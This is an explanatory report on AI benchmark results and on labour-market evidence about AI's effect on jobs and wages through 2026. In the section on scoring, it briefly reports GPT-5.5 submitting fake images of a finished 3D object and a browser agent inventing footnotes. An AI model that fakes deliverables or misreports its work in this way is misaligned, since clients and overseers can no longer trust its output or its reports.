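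METR changed its set of tasks more than once over this period, so neighbouring rows are only roughly comparable. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes METR's November update and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and expected the horizon to reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if that trend continued. At the recent pace, it would get there around the middle of 2027.

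The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were still too hard for it. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

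A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

The bigger limitation is reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that if a model had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, its horizon was only a fourth to a sixth as long. For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

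### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest of the three tests. It consists of 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the complete project. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%.

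By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 completed only 218 of the projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest.

Some of the gain came from the way the evaluators set up the agents. A second agent now reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs until it passed or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals, partly because its tokens cost more. The second agent and the larger budget make it harder to say how much the models themselves improved. The result is still just as relevant to employers, who can also use a second agent and would be willing to pay $150 for a $600 project.

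### Why the same system gets such different scores

GPT-5 took all three tests in 2025. Its work won or tied 38.8% of GDPval comparisons, its time horizon was a little over two hours, and it completed 1.7% of the freelance projects.

The tests cover different work. GDPval's tasks lean towards documents and METR's towards code, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded back-end programming, where models are strong, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. The low automation rate is therefore not an estimate for remote work in general. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other kinds of task, including driving and computer use. According to Epoch AI, METR found that horizons for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter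 than the headline figures, but were growing at about the same rate.

The standard for success differs too. A GDPval grader may prefer a report with a small mistake to a duller one without it, but a client can reject a whole animation because one scene is wrong. If a project has 20 parts and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, only 36% of its projects will be free of mistakes. But length alone doesn't explain the low automation rate, since according to 新智元, the time a project took a person was a poor guide to whether an agent could complete it.

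Automatic scoring can also miss failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. AI judges, tried on the freelance projects, overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of the finished object, and evaluators could detect the fraud only by opening the 3D model.

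Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in February 2026 that such problems make benchmarks poor predictors of job automation. Researchers want tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear endings and leave out much of what makes work difficult. He pointed to GDPval, on which models had matched experts while AI's economic impact remained limited.

The example is weaker than it looks because GDPval's main results came from slow human grading, and a muted economic impact could also reflect slow adoption by employers. Ho got better evidence by trying to automate three parts of his own job. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but the copy gave wrong results. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but even after about forty comments, Ho would rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into Epoch's newsletter, then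 invented the footnotes. Ho estimated that AI had at most a 10% chance of succeeding at each task by the end of 2026, and that the chance would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

Three tasks judged by one person are a small sample, so Epoch ran a larger test. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the test, which covered six models and 11 tasks from Epoch's office, including graphic design and short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Ho had expected METR's time horizon to reach about a day by the end of the year, and it exceeded that. Yet the newer models Hong tested in November still fell short of the standard for an employee.

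Data from AI companies also suggest that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios depend on Naam's method of converting other benchmark scores into METR's measure, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

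### A steady rise across thousands of tasks

Most of these tests cover dozens or hundreds of tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers 6,648. The researchers took task descriptions from O\*NET, used GPT-4 to select those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote realistic examples. Forty-one models from 2023 to 2025 attempted these examples. Workers with experience of each task rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

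Across all the models, 60% of answers were at least minimally sufficient, about half matched an average worker's, and 27% were better. The success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% for the text-based parts of installation and repair jobs. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

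Mertens and colleagues found that AI advances like a rising tide, which improves performance on almost all tasks at once, rather than a crashing wave, which suddenly makes a whole class of tasks feasible. Newer models improved by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Making a task ten times longer lowered the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points. In METR's data, by contrast, making a task about five times longer lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 50%.

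One possible reason is that a long office task often consists of many loosely connected pieces, while one early mistake can ruin a long programming task. Noise could also explain some of the difference. Workers estimated how long the tasks took and gave subjective ratings, and random errors in either would make success appear less closely related to length than it is.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, the best models will do most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. The projection covers only tasks that pass the GPT-4 filter, with the necessary information already in the prompt, so it is of little use for predicting how well models will do physical work or find out what a customer wants.

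### Whether current systems count as general

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They think general intelligence requires breadth across many subjects and enough depth in each. It does not require a mind that works like a person's, or perfection or mastery of everything, which no human has. In their view, critics keep demanding more of machines than they would of a colleague. Results in mathematics in 2026 have strengthened the claim that AI has enough depth.

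The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best opposing case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from their mistakes and build up knowledge of the job, whereas a model begins each session much as it began the last. He compared correcting a model through its prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next, so that no student learns to play. Developers have since given models files and notes that carry over between sessions, but reading notes does not teach a skill the way practice does.

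METR's data give some idea of how much time that accumulated knowledge can save. In a study by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. A model with a time horizon of a working week may therefore be doing tasks that an employee who already knows the work could finish in a day or less.

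Both sides can accept that GPT-3 met the lowest standard for generality in 2020, when one system could do many tasks without task-specific training. They disagree over whether one system now matches skilled people on most cognitive tasks. Chen and his colleagues have the better argument if a task is a self-contained problem with all the necessary information supplied, as in GDPval. But most employees must also work out what is needed, remember it and check the result, and Patel has the better argument if a task includes that work. His definition is more useful here because the question is about jobs, and the tests at Epoch suggest that current systems do not yet match skilled people on most tasks defined that way.

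AI is further from meeting the standard in OpenAI's Charter, which is to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's robot estimates imply that physical tasks take up about 45% of American working hours. An AI that can't do physical tasks would have to outperform people in about nine-tenths of the remaining hours to cover half of all work. Office work pays better on average, so the required share would be lower if work were measured by wages instead of hours, but an agent that fails five out of six freelance projects does not meet the standard by either measure.

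## 2022 to 2026: what happened to employment and wages

An AI system that fails most freelance projects may still do enough of the work of junior employees for a firm to hire fewer of them. No government agency counts the vacancies that disappear for this reason. Economists therefore rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do, then check whether employment since ChatGPT's release has changed more in the highest-ranked occupations than in the lowest-ranked ones.

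### How economists score exposure

The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Human raters and GPT-4 both labelled the tasks that O\*NET lists for each occupation, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for the task without making the work worse. A task is directly exposed if the model alone would be enough, and indirectly exposed if the saving would also require software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.

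The version of the score that many later studies use gives indirectly exposed tasks half weight:

β = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × indirectly exposed tasks) / all tasks

If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed, 8 indirectly exposed and 6 unexposed, its score is (6 + 4) / 20, or 0.5. Eloundou and her colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

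A high score does not mean a job is likely to disappear. If AI halves the time it takes to draft a contract, law firms may employ fewer junior lawyers, or cheaper contracts may bring in more clients.

Newer measures are based on how people use AI. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), the Anthropic study behind the "observed exposure" score for customer service, found that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but actual use covered only 33%. Anthropic also distinguishes automation, where a user hands Claude a whole task, from complementary use, where the user and Claude work on it together. Its usage data exclude use of other companies' models, so they are probably better for ranking occupations than for measuring how much AI each one uses.

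### A growing gap among young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applied the 2023 scores to records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure. In the table, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is set to 100 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released.

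| Workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 | −11% |
| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 | +10% |

Other things besides AI changed after 2022, so the 11% fall does not measure AI's effect. A difference-in-differences comparison allows for some of them by subtracting the change in the less exposed groups from the change in the more exposed ones. Employment in the less exposed groups grew 10%, so the result is −11 − 10, or −21 percentage points. If employment in the more exposed groups had also grown 10%, it would have risen from 100 to 110. It was 89, which is 19% lower.

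The subtraction removes anything that affected both sets of occupations equally. It isolates the effect of AI only if both sets would have grown at the same rate without AI. Much of the disagreement about AI and jobs concerns this assumption. If high interest rates would have held growth in exposed jobs to 2% even without AI, for example, the shortfall due to AI would be 1 − 89/102, or 13%.

A relative decline also doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. The magazine The Argument pointed out that an earlier estimate of 16% could mean that exposed employment fell by 8% while the rest rose by 8%, or that exposed employment didn't fall at all.

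Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of jobs, much as it did in other jobs. This is evidence against a collapse in demand for whole occupations, which would have reduced older workers' employment too.

The pattern also fits how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Anthropic's data and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10% less employment growth among the youngest workers. The association weakened steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers and a small positive relationship with employment among workers over 40. The decline among exposed young workers was also steepest in the states where people used Claude most. These findings are harder to explain without AI than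 the overall gap is, but none of them proves that AI caused the gap.

### What changed between the versions

The study's headline figure has risen from 13% to 16% to 19%, but this exaggerates how fast the gap grew, because the method also changed. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline from a model that compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm-wide cut in hiring would not be counted as an effect of AI. The 19% figure comes from the simpler comparison in the table. On that measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points over the next eleven months.

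The within-firm estimates have become less reliable. After the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations, these estimates still pointed to a decline, but their precision varied with which firms were included. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarizes the revision, accepts that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

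The revision is more cautious in other ways. The November version said that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models spread. The August version reports that exposed occupations boomed relative to others during the pandemic and then fell back. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation also cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 percentage points to 9, and leaves it only weakly significant. This adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, because AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, and a high share of graduates may therefore be part of the reason an occupation is vulnerable. The researchers treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

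ADP's clients may also be unrepresentative of the country. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell 13.2 percentage points behind that of the least exposed group between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was 2.2 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (23.1 and 21.3 points) but differ on education, health and public administration. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain some of the disagreement, but the payroll study probably describes young people in white-collar industries better than young people in general.

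### Fewer hires and few extra layoffs

In the ADP data, the difference in young workers' employment between highly exposed and barely exposed occupations came from hiring rather than departures. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

Unemployment can rise in the same way, without extra layoffs. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

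u = s / (s + f)

With a separation rate of 1.5% and a job-finding rate of 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If the job-finding rate drops to 25%, unemployment rises to 5.7%, even though the separation rate hasn't changed.

Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland reports in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in the exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs faster than other workers.

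Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso studied how much AI exposure contributes to national unemployment. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they found that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories and among people in highly exposed occupations, but that too few workers belong to both groups to explain the national trend. In *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they attributed about half of the fall in job finding since mid-2023 to less exposed workers and called AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

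The Dallas Fed reached a slightly different conclusion in January 2026. It found that young people's employment in exposed occupations was lower mainly because fewer of them were moving straight into jobs from outside the labour force, not because of layoffs or because unemployed people were struggling to find work. Classification may explain part of the difference. The government's household survey usually assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data.

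Call centres provide some of the strongest evidence for displacement, and the change there is recent. Revelio Labs found eight quarters of worldwide decline, the only year-on-year falls in its data since 2009, and the latest was the steepest. Operators plan further savings, and the chief executive of the outsourcing company TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut customer-support costs by 25% to 50%. Only 10.8% of call-centre workers who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where typical pay was 7% to 13% higher.

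Offshore call centres can grow even while AI reduces the work in each call. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade labour across borders by reducing language barriers. A company could then move calls from Ohio to Manila instead of automating them. The continued growth of outsourcing in the Philippines therefore does not rule out job losses caused by AI in richer countries, where Revelio Labs found that the decline began.

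### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Some employers say that AI has replaced staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted roughly 55,000 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI that year, less than 5% of all the cuts they announced.

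These layoff announcements are weak evidence in either direction. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that AI is a scapegoat, because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. His argument is too strong, because a firm can cut staff without automating any whole job if AI makes the remaining workers faster. The announcements can also understate AI's effect, because they leave out vacancies that companies decide not to fill.

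Reports collected by the Federal Reserve's regional banks illustrate both problems. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), a staffing firm in the Boston area said that some large companies had made selective layoffs to save money but that AI was not a factor. An IT services company had paused its hiring plans while it considered using AI instead, and a count of layoffs would not include that pause.

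### The slowdown that began before ChatGPT

Job vacancies in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, then dropped sharply for the rest of the year. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two economists at Google, found this in a database of more than 238 million American job advertisements.

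The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022 and eventually raised them by more than five percentage points. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to expand and discourage investors from funding those that don't yet make a profit. About 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of workers in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

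They also argue that AI could not have had an effect so quickly. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. OpenAI had given outside developers access to ChatGPT's underlying model only in March of that year, and it did not release a version of ChatGPT for large companies until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of businesses with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

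Their explanation for why the young suffered most is arithmetical. In an occupation with 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65, all hiring stops for a year but nobody leaves early. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired. The 26-to-30 group loses its oldest 100 members but gains the former 25-year-olds, so its size doesn't change. A hiring freeze that applies equally to all ages can therefore look as if it affected only the young.

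Advertisements for junior and senior posts in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel, and those for junior posts stabilised sooner. This fits poorly with the view that AI is replacing juniors in particular. However, advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring, partly because AI makes them so easy to write that employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that factors other than AI probably explain at least some of the decline among exposed young workers before 2024. In their within-firm comparison, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024.

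They do not accept that interest rates explain the rest. Using estimates of how strongly each occupation responds to rate changes, they found that the jobs most exposed to AI were, on average, less sensitive to rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates but barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed groups was almost unchanged after they adjusted for rate sensitivity. The test is not conclusive, because the estimates come from before 2020 and mainly reflect how rates affect goods-producing industries, so they may miss what happened to software companies in 2022.

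The more persuasive reply is that the gap kept widening. Relative to the least exposed occupations, the most exposed rose about 13 points during the pandemic and have since fallen about 30. They returned to their pre-pandemic level in late 2022, then fell about another 17 points. The decline continued after interest rates had stabilised and then started to fall. If the decline had been only a reaction to low interest rates and pandemic hiring, it should have eased by then.

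Ageing doesn't fully account for the gap either. It explains why a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group, but not why the freeze would be more severe in exposed occupations. The payroll study also found that workers were ageing out of the group at about the same rate as before, and that a similar gap existed among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

Factors other than AI may also explain weak hiring of young workers. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much, which hurts newcomers because they depend on new vacancies. According to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, young adults at every level of education have fallen behind other workers in employment growth. Since those without degrees tend to do work less exposed to AI, AI can't easily explain the whole problem. Remote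 work may also contribute, because it makes new staff harder to train. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weak junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data, the link with AI remained.

Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably explain most of the early decline in exposed jobs. They explain the divergence among young workers since 2024 much less convincingly, and AI is the most obvious remaining cause. It is still uncertain how much of that divergence AI accounts for.

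### Studies that find little or no effect

If AI were keeping recent graduates out of work, their unemployment rate should have jumped in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market and more firms used AI than ever. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in the government's monthly household survey among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in school. This group's unemployment rate is always nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

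Unemployment among young graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

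This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because an effect that began in 2023 or 2024 would already have affected the earlier summers used for comparison. The study also measures something different from the payroll research. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey, while the payroll data would show one programmer fewer. Both studies could be right if young people who fail to get AI-exposed jobs find other work. The payroll data suggest that many do, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

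The strongest evidence against an early effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare people and workplaces that used chatbots with those that didn't, instead of relying on scores of what AI might do. They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. Workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor eliminated more jobs than others. Employment of young workers declined in exposed occupations, as in the United States, but the decline was no greater where employers had adopted AI.

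That last Danish result makes it hard to attribute the American decline to AI from 2022 onwards. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the Danish data stop in 2024, when most users had a chatbot and very few had an agent.

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution, measured how quickly the mix of American occupations was changing. They used the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the mix of November 2022. In 2025 they reported that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had in the early years of the internet, and that the change had started before ChatGPT. Their measure would detect a mass movement out of office work, but not firms hiring fewer 23-year-olds and keeping more 40-year-olds in the same occupation.

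Anthropic's own economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, also found little effect. They compared workers in the occupations with the highest observed exposure with workers in occupations with none, and found no systematic increase in unemployment since ChatGPT's release. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14% relative to the rest. Massenkoff and McCrory call this result barely statistically significant and note that some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or chosen other careers.

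Evidence from whole industries is mixed. A review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, who found that industries more exposed to AI gained jobs through 2024. It also cites Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, who found that exposed industries hired fewer young people right after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have begun earlier. Both findings can be true, because a growing industry can still hire fewer young people.

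### Pay has changed less than hiring

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, although pay might be expected to fall if employers wanted fewer workers in exposed occupations. People who stayed in the same exposed job received slightly smaller real raises than others, but starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The data exclude bonuses, shares and commissions, which make up much of the pay in finance and technology, so any cuts to these would not appear in the results.

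*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), an investment firm's study of 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, reports the opposite pattern. After 2023, it found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations where people used Claude most, but no detectable change in employment. The decline was 24.3% among service workers, while top earners had no significant loss.

That distribution is strange for an effect of AI, because people use AI most in well-paid office work. Pay for low-wage service jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic and then slowed, and in a before-and-after comparison the slowdown could look like an effect of AI. The result needs to be confirmed with data that follow individual workers.

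Pay is also, in principle, an ambiguous sign of automation. David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued that automation can raise or lower pay, depending on which tasks it replaces. When computers took over the simple parts of an accounting clerk's job, the remaining work required more expertise, so fewer people could do it and pay rose. Inventory clerks' pay fell because computers took over the most skilled parts of their job, leaving work that more people could do. If AI has both effects, average wages may barely change even though many jobs have changed.

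### Adoption and the national figures

Many businesses use AI, but often only in limited ways. By late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The figure for large businesses was 12% in the third quarter of 2025, but that survey covered only AI used to produce goods or services, so the two figures may not be comparable. The Dallas Fed's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier.

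Much of this use seems to be occasional. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day.

Very few firms used AI for production in 2023, so AI is unlikely to have caused a large national fall in hiring that year. By 2026 it had spread far enough to affect hiring in some occupations, and the evidence for such an effect became stronger at around the same time.

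The largest estimate of the total effect is that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in 2026 than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes this estimate to the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Entry-level posts also make up a smaller share of job advertisements than usual in industries that use AI widely.

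Employment did fall by 700,000, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that a straight-line trend would have continued through a pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. The researchers say AI may not fully explain it. In May, economists at the New York Fed found little connection between overall AI exposure and falling job advertisements, according to Fortune (2026). On the same day, Goldman Sachs reported that the mismatch between available workers and available jobs had fallen below its pre-pandemic level.

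The national unemployment figures for November 2026 suggest that there were few layoffs. The number of Americans unemployed for less than five weeks fell by 623,000 over the year, about two-thirds of the fall in total unemployment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But firms were not hiring much either. The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, so average real pay fell.

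Analysts disagree about why job growth stopped. Carl Weinberg of the consultancy High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one and the labour force is shrinking. The shrinking labour force is poor evidence of hidden unemployment caused by AI. Discouraged workers, who want a job but think none is available, do leave the labour force, but there were only 328,000 of them and the number was falling.

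People who run AI companies had expected more job losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That period runs until 2030, so his warning cannot be judged yet. In May 2026 Altman said AI had so far eliminated fewer entry-level white-collar jobs than he had expected. His statement is more informative because he was comparing his own expectation with the results.

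### Tasks, occupations and total employment

There is little dispute that AI does some of the work in a wide range of occupations, and that people delegate many of those tasks to it entirely. None of the studies that find small effects on employment contradicts this.

The evidence indicates that AI has displaced workers in call centres and, less certainly, reduced entry-level hiring in exposed office jobs. The main disagreement about young workers is how much AI contributed to the 19% gap in the payroll data. It could account for nearly all of the gap or only a small part. Experienced workers in the same occupations have so far lost little or nothing, which is why figures for whole occupations show little change.

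AI has had no visible effect on total employment. Even the payroll data imply only a small one. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of ADP's sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the entire 21-point difference, and none of the young people who weren't hired as a result found other work, total employment in the sample would be about 1.2% lower than without AI (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21). The true effect is probably smaller, because many of those young people found other jobs.

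## Explanations of the gap between capability and job losses

By late 2026 AI could finish week-long software tasks and prove famous theorems, yet total employment had barely changed. There are five main explanations, and several can be true at once. AI may make too many mistakes over long tasks. It may do only part of each job. By lowering prices, it may bring in enough new business to keep people employed. Firms may be slow to adopt it. Or it may still lack abilities that most jobs require.

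Slow adoption and missing abilities are the hardest explanations to reconcile. If slow adoption is the main cause, machines can already do much more paid work than employers give them. If the main cause is instead that machines lack the abilities to do that work, general capability has not arrived in the sense that matters for jobs.

### Small error rates over long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it makes no mistakes is

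P = pⁿ

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | About 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | About 690 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long. By the same arithmetic, a time horizon of a working week is less useful to an employer than it sounds. If mistakes occur at a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task has a 99% chance only on tasks shorter than about 35 minutes. The true figure is probably lower, because requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened the horizon by a factor of four to six in METR's measurements, whereas a constant rate would shorten it by a factor of about three.

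*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes reliability from capability. Reliability includes whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with changed conditions and can recognise when it is likely to fail. According to *New Paper*, daily.dev's summary of the research, 14 models had become much more accurate over 18 months but only modestly more reliable. Their consistency scores on repeated tasks ranged from 30% to 75%, and they were worst at detecting their own errors.

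That last weakness matters because the best objection to the formula is that agents can correct themselves. If an agent caught and fixed four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 99%, and its success rate over 20 steps would rise from 36% to 82%. An agent that can't tell when it is wrong needs a person to check its work, and checking can cost almost as much as doing the job.

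In *When will AI transform the economy*, the software engineer andreinfante applies this to a firm that translates non-fiction books. A human translator takes 300 hours to translate a book of 5,000 sentences and costs $18,000. Checking a machine translation takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, plus the cost of redoing wrong sentences. Each wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in lost business. The table is based on the assumptions that redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch and that the machine costs nothing.

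| Sentences the machine gets right | Cost with human checking | Cost without checking | Human hours under the cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20,400 | $200,000 | 300 (no machine) |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | 250 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | 0 |

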